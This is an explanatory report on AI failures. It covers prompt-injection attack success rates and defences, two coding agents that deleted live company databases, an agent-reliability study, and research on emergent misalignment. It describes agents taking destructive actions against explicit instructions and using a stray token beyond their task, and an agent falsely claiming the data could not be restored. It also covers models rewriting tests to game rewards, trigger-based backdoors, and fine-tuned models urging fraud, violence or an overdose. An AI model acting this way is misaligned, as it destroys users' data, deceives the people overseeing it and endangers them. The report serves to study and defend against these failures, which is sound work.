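| Training on known attacks | Teaches the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Filters | Use a separate model to screen for suspicious text | 71% for one, above 90% for three others |
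| Repeat run | Runs the assistant again with a harmless request and flags any action it repeats | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the careful-wording defences and 2% for the trained model. Those figures accurately measured how often old attacks succeed on average, but a real attacker needs only one text that works and can choose it after studying the defence.

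Old attacks also make poor training material. A model trained on them may do well in tests on similar attacks only because it has learned to recognise that collection. After training on the ring positions, KataGo learned to beat one attacker but lost to slight variations on that attacker's trick.

The adaptive attackers had advantages that a criminal might not. They had a lot of computing power, and when they attacked filters they could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues defend this as standard practice in security, which assumes that the attacker knows how the system works. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and human attackers as a group succeeded on every task. But a task counted as broken if anyone in the crowd broke it, so the human figure is weak evidence of what one person could do in an afternoon.

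### How small chances add up

An attacker can also simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
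|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The same calculation gave the number of crash-free miles for driverless cars. When *p* is 1%, the attacker needs about 300 attempts, which takes little effort if each attempt is an email.

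Real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan measured how often very strong attacks got past Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The last column below uses the formula.

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

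The success rate grows more slowly over repeated attempts than the formula predicts because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, if attacks always succeed on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, the success rate stays at 1% however many times the attacker tries. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. A success rate for a single attempt therefore can't show how well a system will resist a persistent attacker, so developers need to publish results for many attempts.

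### Attack success rates in 2026

Some developers now do this in system cards, the test reports they publish with their models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison from Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5. The comparison gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
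|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a new release did not always bring much more robustness. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that developers' choices greatly affect robustness.

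Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own models do best, and helped to build the test. TechFeed reports that it worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to build it, which makes a rigged test unlikely. The test has 28 scenarios and a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, so the objection that Nasr and colleagues raise applies to it, and Opus 5 might do worse against someone who studied that model in particular. The test replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly, so its figures cannot be compared directly with those for Opus 4.5.

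How often attacks succeed also depends on what the assistant is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

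Three months later, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Either the newer model was more vulnerable in coding tasks or it faced a stronger attacker, but the percentages alone don't show which.

Assistants that use web browsers are a particular concern because they read pages that anybody can write. Anthropic tested its browser assistant against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 13.8% against the older Sonnet 4. With the newest safeguards, the rates were 1.4% and 2.0%. The older model with safeguards did better than the newer one without them, so most of the improvement came from the safeguards.

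By July, Anthropic was reporting no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* interprets this optimistically. But if the scenarios were a random sample, attackers might still be able to break as many as 2.3% of such scenarios, by the 3/*n* rule. Even if professional attackers found nothing, someone with a new approach still might, as in the Go experiments, where new attackers beat KataGo after it had learned to beat an earlier one.

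OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker named GPT-Red. In August 2026 it reported that direct attacks, in which the user gives the hostile instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in emails, webpages, files and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time, and smaller versions of the model did slightly better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that these are rates per attempt in OpenAI's tests, not the chance of a real breach.

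Even at the best of these rates, an attacker who targets many people could succeed against a lot of them. Suppose an attacker sends 15 emails to each of 10,000 people whose assistants resist attacks as well as Opus 5 did. If the 2.0% rate held outside the test, about 200 of those assistants would follow the attacker's instructions.

### Whether anyone can solve it

David C thinks it is very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because nothing inside a language model separates instructions from data. He compares the model to a deputy who can always be confused into using their authority for someone else. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had spread faster than secure ways of building them, and he fears that AI products will bring a similar wave of breaches.

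In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). It was discussing the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which can click and type on its user's behalf. In one internal test, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent was preparing an out-of-office reply when it followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

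But OpenAI expects the risk to keep falling. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses automated attackers to find weaknesses before criminals do. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, the company hopes to make attacks steadily harder by training against each new one. The Go results partly support this, since every defence made attacks harder, but they also suggest that the work would never be finished.

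A model with no built-in boundary between instructions and information might still be trained to fail only rarely. People also receive both in the same language, and an office worker who reads "transfer the money today" in a stranger's email usually knows not to obey. Workers still fall for fraud, however, so banks require a second signature on large payments. The strongest argument against relying on training alone is that a company can't tell from a test whether the remaining failures are rare or undiscovered.

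Some engineers therefore limit what an assistant can do if a stranger's text fools it. David C favours a rule that the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in an online discussion. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to company files until it had finished. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so it holds whatever the email says.

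Microsoft has developed a more flexible version called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It uses information-flow control, in which software labels data by origin and sensitivity and checks the labels before allowing an action. For example, FIDES would block a request to send a confidential file outside the company if a stranger's email had influenced the request.

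Such a rule could have stopped EchoLeak without making the model harder to fool, provided it covered every way data could leave. That is hard to ensure. Copilot could not send email, but the data left through the ordinary display of an answer. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot, which makes it safer but less useful. An employee who wants help replying to a customer's complaint needs an assistant that can read both the complaint and the customer's file.

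Limiting what the system can access also doesn't protect a recruiter who uses it to score CVs. An applicant's hidden line can change the score even if the system can't open confidential files or send anything. The recruiter has to read the CVs or accept that some applicants will manipulate their scores.

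## Coding agents that deleted company databases

An AI agent can do serious damage during an ordinary job for its rightful user, without the attacker that prompt injection requires. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a developer's systems, deleted a business's live database. Both users had given instructions that should have prevented this. They eventually got their data back, but at first they had good reason to think it was gone.

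### A deletion during a code freeze

Replit runs a website where people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025 and wrote about it as he went. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was also under a "code and action freeze", which should have stopped any change to the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

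When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment", Tom's Hardware reported. It also said, falsely, that the deletion could not be undone. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that restores a project, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and recovered his data, according to the software blogger Jack Vanlightly.

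The false advice was a hallucination, like the invented cases in court filings. It could have harmed Lemkin more than the deletion did, because a user who believed it would have given up on data he could still restore.

### Nine seconds in April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

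The agent ran into a login credential that did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. To do so it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses and did not know that it also allowed every other operation. With a single request to Railway, the agent deleted the volume, which held both the live database and its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

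The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

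Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the request, the token and the lack of confirmation. He disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token carries full powers, saying that narrower ones existed but that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice clear. He also says that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but programs that sent the same request directly had no such delay until Railway added one that week.

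### The agent's part and the system's part

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Change nothing without permission | Never guess; run no destructive commands unless asked |
| What the agent did | Deleted the live database | Deleted the volume that held the live database and its backups |
| What the setup allowed | Changes to the live database during a freeze | Full powers for one token, and instant deletion |
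| How the data came back | Lemkin used Replit's rollback | Railway recovered it |

The PocketOS agent made several bad choices in a row. It treated deletion as a fix for a login problem, searched unrelated files for a key, and used the key without checking what it would affect. A careful developer would have stopped at the first of these and asked. Crane stresses that he was paying for the best model on the market. Anthropic had released a successor eight days earlier, but a model one release behind is still advanced.

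Written rules gave weak protection. One rule the agent listed afterwards forbade destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A request to Railway is not a Git command, but any developer would see that a ban on erasing code history also covers erasing the company's data. A plain-language rule leaves the model to judge what it covers, and nothing enforces the rule if the model judges badly. Crane concludes that such rules are advisory and that the systems carrying out the agent's requests have to enforce the limits.

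The agent's widely publicised "confession" is poor evidence of why it acted, although Crane treats it as testimony. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question and with access to the record of its actions. It could use that record to list the rules and the steps that broke them, but Crane could have done the same. Its account of its motives may be as unreliable as the Replit agent's account of the rollback. As Steimers and Schneider warn, an explanation can be coherent but inaccurate.

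Any one of several ordinary precautions, none of which needs a better model, would have prevented the loss at PocketOS or made it trivial: a token that could manage only web addresses, a confirmation that only a person could give, a delay before deletion, or a backup stored elsewhere that the company could reach. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model.

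However, Railway's system had accepted such requests from ordinary programs for years. The design was tolerable while people seldom sent a deletion request by mistake. Abdelwahab argues that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. In the terms of the harm formula, the share of failures that nobody caught had always been high, and agents raised the number of failures.

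Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own connector, which offers a fixed list of actions and short-lived tokens. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. At PocketOS, the agent found an old token in a file and used it to send a request directly. Another agent could do the same on any computer where such a token remains, even with Railway's connector installed.

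### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Two deletions cannot show whether agents in general are becoming more dependable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tried to measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, presented at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They took four qualities that engineers demand of systems in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures. They define reliability broadly, to include robustness and calibration.

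| Dimension | What a good agent does | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Gets the same result each time, by similar steps and at similar cost | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Copes when wording, tools or data formats change | Reworded each task five ways, made tools fail, renamed data fields |
| Predictability | Gives confidence ratings that match its results | Asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
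| Safety | Breaks few rules, and does little harm when it breaks one | Had another model, GPT-4o, read the record of each task |

They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The team used 165 questions from GAIA, which require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service worker who can change bookings and issue refunds. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

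The team turned off random word choice in the models that allowed it. Small differences between runs remain, for instance because a busy server groups its calculations differently, and over a long task they can lead an agent to take different actions.

The main measure of consistency concerns results. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p*. The variance of its result, a standard measure of spread, is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. The score compares the actual variance with this maximum:

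1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

The researchers estimate *p* from the five runs and average the score over all tasks.

| Chance of solving the task | Consistency score | Chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| 0% | 1 | 0% |

An agent that solves a task 80% of the time scores only 0.36 for consistency, and it has about a two-in-three chance of failing at least once in five attempts. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score because its results are predictable.

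Agents with the same accuracy can have very different scores. Suppose two agents each solve 60% of a hundred tasks. If one always solves the same 60 tasks, it scores 1, and its owner can assign it only those tasks. If the other has a 60% chance of solving each task, it scores 0.04, and its owner can't tell which results to trust.

With only five runs, inconsistent agents tend to look more consistent than they are. An agent with an 80% chance of success will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck, and its consistency score will average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. Every model had the same number of runs, so this affects comparisons between models less than the scores themselves. Readers also found a mistake in this calculation in an early preprint, so consistency figures taken from that version may be unreliable.

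### What two years of new models changed

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months the study covers, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Consistency was among the weakest areas. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and even the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

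Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a large model has more ways to attempt a task and so varies more between runs. The consistency formula probably contributes as well, since a weak model that fails a hard task every time scores as perfectly consistent on that task.

Calibration did improve, especially in Claude models, although every agent remained badly overconfident on the airline tasks. The researchers also measured discrimination, which is whether an agent reports higher confidence on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. A model that reports 70% confidence on every task and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. It is more useful than calibration to someone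 supervising a coding agent, since PocketOS, for example, would have needed a warning about one particular step.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. The team scores safety as one minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, where 1 is the worst severity. An agent that did something catastrophic in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99, so the team reports safety separately from the overall score.

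The samples are also too small to give a good estimate of how often catastrophes happen. Twenty-six tasks run five times each make 130 runs per model. If a model made no severe mistakes in any of them, its true rate of severe mistakes could still be about 2.3%, by the same 3/*n* rule used for crash-free miles. Since the runs repeat the same few tasks, the real uncertainty is greater.

Nearly all models coped with failing tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the task with the typos and abbreviations of real users. Rabanser and colleagues find this pattern counterintuitive, but their method may explain part of it. They injected a fault into 20% of the agents' tool calls. According to their published pseudocode, the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of the faults would survive all three retries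 (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would have met an error in about 2% of its calls. If the tests ran that way, the high scores are weak evidence that the models handle faults well.

The study has other limits, most of which the team acknowledges. Its two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and neither puts an agent in charge of a company's servers. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes its actions on. A different scaffold, such as Cursor, could make the same model look more or less reliable. The safety results depend on GPT-4o, which also makes mistakes.

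Rabanser and colleagues also argue that tests like theirs could have exposed the Replit agent's weakness before release, for instance by rewording the instruction not to delete the database. This is plausible, but they matched their measures to an incident they already knew about. The test would have worked only if someone had thought to give the agent a live database and a reason to delete it.

### Whether better models will make reliability redundant

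Rabanser and colleagues say reliability needs separate attention because current models are nowhere near perfect accuracy. They accept that a model that is always right would also always be consistent. But they expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so models should continue to fall short of perfect accuracy.

By their own formula, a model with average accuracy *a* has a consistency score of at least (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, so the model could be anything from erratic to perfectly consistent. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. On a fixed set of tasks, then, the sceptic is right that a sufficiently accurate model must be consistent, even if its accuracy is below 100%.

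This point is weaker in practice for two reasons. People give better models harder work, so accuracy on the tasks people assign may not reach 99%. Consistency also measures only whether an agent fails. An agent that fails 1% of its tasks has 99% accuracy whether those failures misname a folder or delete the customer records.

Rabanser and colleagues also note that consistency is not always useful, since someone who uses a model to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. It matters more when an agent works alone. They write that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant for someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts without review. They suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to live systems. PocketOS had confined its agent's task to a test system,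 but the token gave it access to the live one.

### How small errors add up

An agent may take a hundred steps on one task, reading files, running tests and editing code. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing a task of *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. With 99% success per step, an agent would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

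| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Real agents do better than this when they can notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step repairs nine out of every ten errors, its effective success rate rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The PocketOS agent could not repair its deletion of a volume. Railway's 48-hour delay makes such deletions repairable without any change to the model, which is why undo functions matter more for agents that take many steps.

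*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents that run on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong overall figure. This matters when one agent checks another. If each agent missed 10% of errors independently, 1% would get past both. Two copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same errors, so more than 1% would probably get through.

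METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of real tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time (its 50% time horizon), but only 27-minute tasks four times out of five (its 80% horizon), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

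Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. METR gave OpenAI's slightly earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 was therefore a great advance only for companies that could accept failure half the time, and not for those that needed an 80% success rate.

The gap is wider than a steady accumulation of errors would produce. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27. Opus 4.5 evidently failed some short tasks it should have managed and completed some long ones it would have been expected to fail, so a task's length was a poor guide to whether it would succeed. This fits the weak discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues found, meaning that agents could not tell which tasks were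 hard for them and which were easy.

These estimates are rough. METR's original set of tasks had only 14 that would take a person eight hours or more, and the upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length, which lowered the upper end to 2.3 times the estimate. The expanded set is now also too easy to measure newer models well, and some of them have inflated their results by cheating on the tasks.

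### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public archive, groups press reports of harm involving AI by event. Its entry on SaaStr lists Replit's deletion as incident 1152, with five reports, and its entry on the Railway API lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, with three. If the numbers run in order, the database added about 317 incidents in the nine months between the two, or about 35 a month.

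The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated tracker that was adding about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. It grows almost ten times as fast as the other collection, though the two cover much the same world. Most of the difference must come from how they find and define incidents, so a rise in either total could reflect a change in collection as easily as a change in AI.

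Automated entries can also preserve mistakes from early news coverage. The AI-written summary on the OECD's PocketOS page, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss". Crane believed this that weekend, but Railway recovered the data soon afterwards.

Neither collection can give a failure rate, and the same is true of the database of court filings. Pan and colleagues point out that incident collections rarely record exposure, such as how many hours agents worked or how many commands they ran. They therefore use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. The second deletion happened nine months after the first and involved a much newer model, but this does not show whether coding agents became more or less dangerous in between.

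Many incidents probably never reach either collection. These two became public because both founders posted about them while they were angry and their data was missing. A company that restores a deleted table within the hour has little reason to tell anyone and some reason to keep it quiet. The known cases therefore lean towards dramatic losses and small firms with outspoken founders.

Company filings provide little information about these incidents. US public companies have to describe their material risks in annual reports, and *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. However, these companies can describe AI as a risk in general terms without listing the damage their agents have caused, and small private firms don't file such reports.

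CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed combining mandatory reports to an independent body with voluntary reports and reports from the public and journalists. In April 2025 the American non-profit MITRE opened a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems. The site is mainly for deliberate attacks, such as tampering with a model, rather than accidental deletions.

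More incident reports would not be enough to calculate a failure rate, which also requires knowing how much agents are used. Pan and colleagues want registries that publish how many agents are in use, for how many hours, or with how many calls to tools. Hosting companies could supply these figures more easily than journalists because the requests pass through their systems. But Railway's system handled the PocketOS request exactly as it would have handled one from a person's script, so Railway would need a way to recognise agents before it could count what they do.

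## A language model that turned hostile after training on insecure code

Companies often fine-tune a language model for a particular job by training it further on a few thousand examples of that job. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow job can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole.

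The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and recommended fraud or violence to someone who wanted money fast. When a user wrote only that they were bored, it suggested a large dose of sleeping pills. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment" because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

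This laboratory experiment hurt nobody, but experts had not expected its results. Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and they rated the real ones highly surprising. A company that fine-tunes a model to write code will mostly test the code it writes and might never ask it about historical figures, so it could miss this kind of hostility.

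### What the control models rule out

The team compared the insecure-code model with several others, each of which tests a simpler explanation.

| Comparison model | Simpler explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | The model always gave such answers | Never gave them |
| Fine-tuned on the same requests with secure code | Any extra training on code does this | No misalignment |
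| Fine-tuned on the same insecure code, which users now request for teaching | The code itself does this | No misalignment |
| Jailbroken, so that it goes along with harmful requests | The model has lost its safety training | Obeyed more harmful requests, but was less misaligned on several tests |

The teaching version is the most informative because the code is identical and only the apparent intention differs. One reading is that training makes the model more like someone who would hide a security flaw in a stranger's program, and that such a person would also give cruel advice.

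The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. These models became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

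### Replications and a disputed control

The original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Other teams have since produced it in many models, using training data that contained no code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset caused broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss it.

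The researchers also got the effect from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer and has no bad examples to copy. A score carries little information, so they suspect that the training draws on something already present in the model. In their chain of thought, some of these models referred to playing a "bad boy" character.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on four open models, using bad medical, legal and security advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used medical, financial and sports data and a much larger set of questions.

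| Study | Narrow training data | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Insecure code | 8 | 20% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Bad medical, legal or security advice | 8 | 17% to 35% |
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | Medical, financial or sports data | 168 | 27% to 35% |
| Nadaf | Insecure code | 8 | 1.8% to 5.2% |

The table can't show whether the effect is growing, because the models, questions and graders differ. It does show that training on bad advice reliably causes misalignment and that the effect of insecure code can be much weaker. Nadaf's result also casts some doubt on the teaching control. His models trained on insecure code "for education" gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, slightly more often than those trained on the plain version. He used one open model with 14 billion weights, far weaker than GPT-4o,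 so the control may hold only in models capable enough to recognize the difference in intention.

Almost all the data that causes emergent misalignment comes from other language models. Vetter and colleagues did not reliably produce it by fine-tuning models on human-written web pages about villains and domination, but question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did cause it. OpenAI's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written vulnerable code and wrong maths answers. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, fewer than 1% of the models' answers were misaligned. The risk therefore seems small for a company that trains on its own staff's imperfect work. It is greater for one that trains on machine-written text or lets outsiders supply the training data.

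Some researchers doubt that the model acquires anything like malice. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that fine-tuning merely removes the controls that developers add after pretraining, exposing the raw text predictor underneath. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is not the full explanation. A version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training scored 7% for misalignment, all in a few narrow areas, and became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice. Lost controls do seem to play a part, however, since Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the parts of a model associated with refusing requests and with its identity as an assistant.

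### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Few developers would choose to train a model on insecure code, but many train models with automatic scoring, and models learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. This is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a working program may alter the tests that check the program. OpenAI's team studied a model that had learned to do this about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on the usual misalignment questions, but it was more likely than a comparison model to claim results from tools it did not have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal.

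Anthropic reported a broader effect in November 2025, in work led by Monte MacDiarmid. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes how the company trained the model in that work, first on invented documents about specific coding hacks and then on the kind of coding tasks it uses for its real products. The model cheated on a large share of the tasks and began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. After standard safety training, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as a coding agent.

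The case is artificial because the model learned the tricks in advance from invented documents. But the cheating itself developed during ordinary training tasks. The result after safety training is more worrying, because a developer who tested the model only in conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Behavioural tests can show that a model has changed, but not what changed inside it. A language model processes text through layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. People can rarely interpret a single number, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that is trained to rewrite the list as a combination of a few recognisable parts. Researchers use it in five steps.

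1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. OpenAI's team used the middle layer of GPT-4o.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each list of activations, *x*, from a much larger stock of units, only a few of which may be active at once:

   *x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant, *f*₁ is how strongly the first unit is active, and *d*₁ is that unit's direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as *x*. Training reduces the gap between the two sides. One autoencoder for the open model Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 units for 4,096 activations and allows 64 units to be active at a time, so more than 99.9% of the *f* values are zero.
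3. They label each unit by working out what the texts that activate it most have in common. A language model often drafts the label.
4. They give the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning, and list the units whose average activity rose most.
5. They steer the model by adding a multiple of one unit's direction to the activations, so that *x* becomes *x* + *αd*. A positive *α* strengthens the unit and a negative one suppresses it. If the model's behaviour changes as expected from the label, the unit helps to cause that behaviour.

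The last step matters most, because a unit may be active whenever a model misbehaves without having any influence on what it does.

### The persona behind the effect

OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million units. The team picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts, steered the model with each one, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a role. Strengthening it in the normal GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine units were related to sarcasm.

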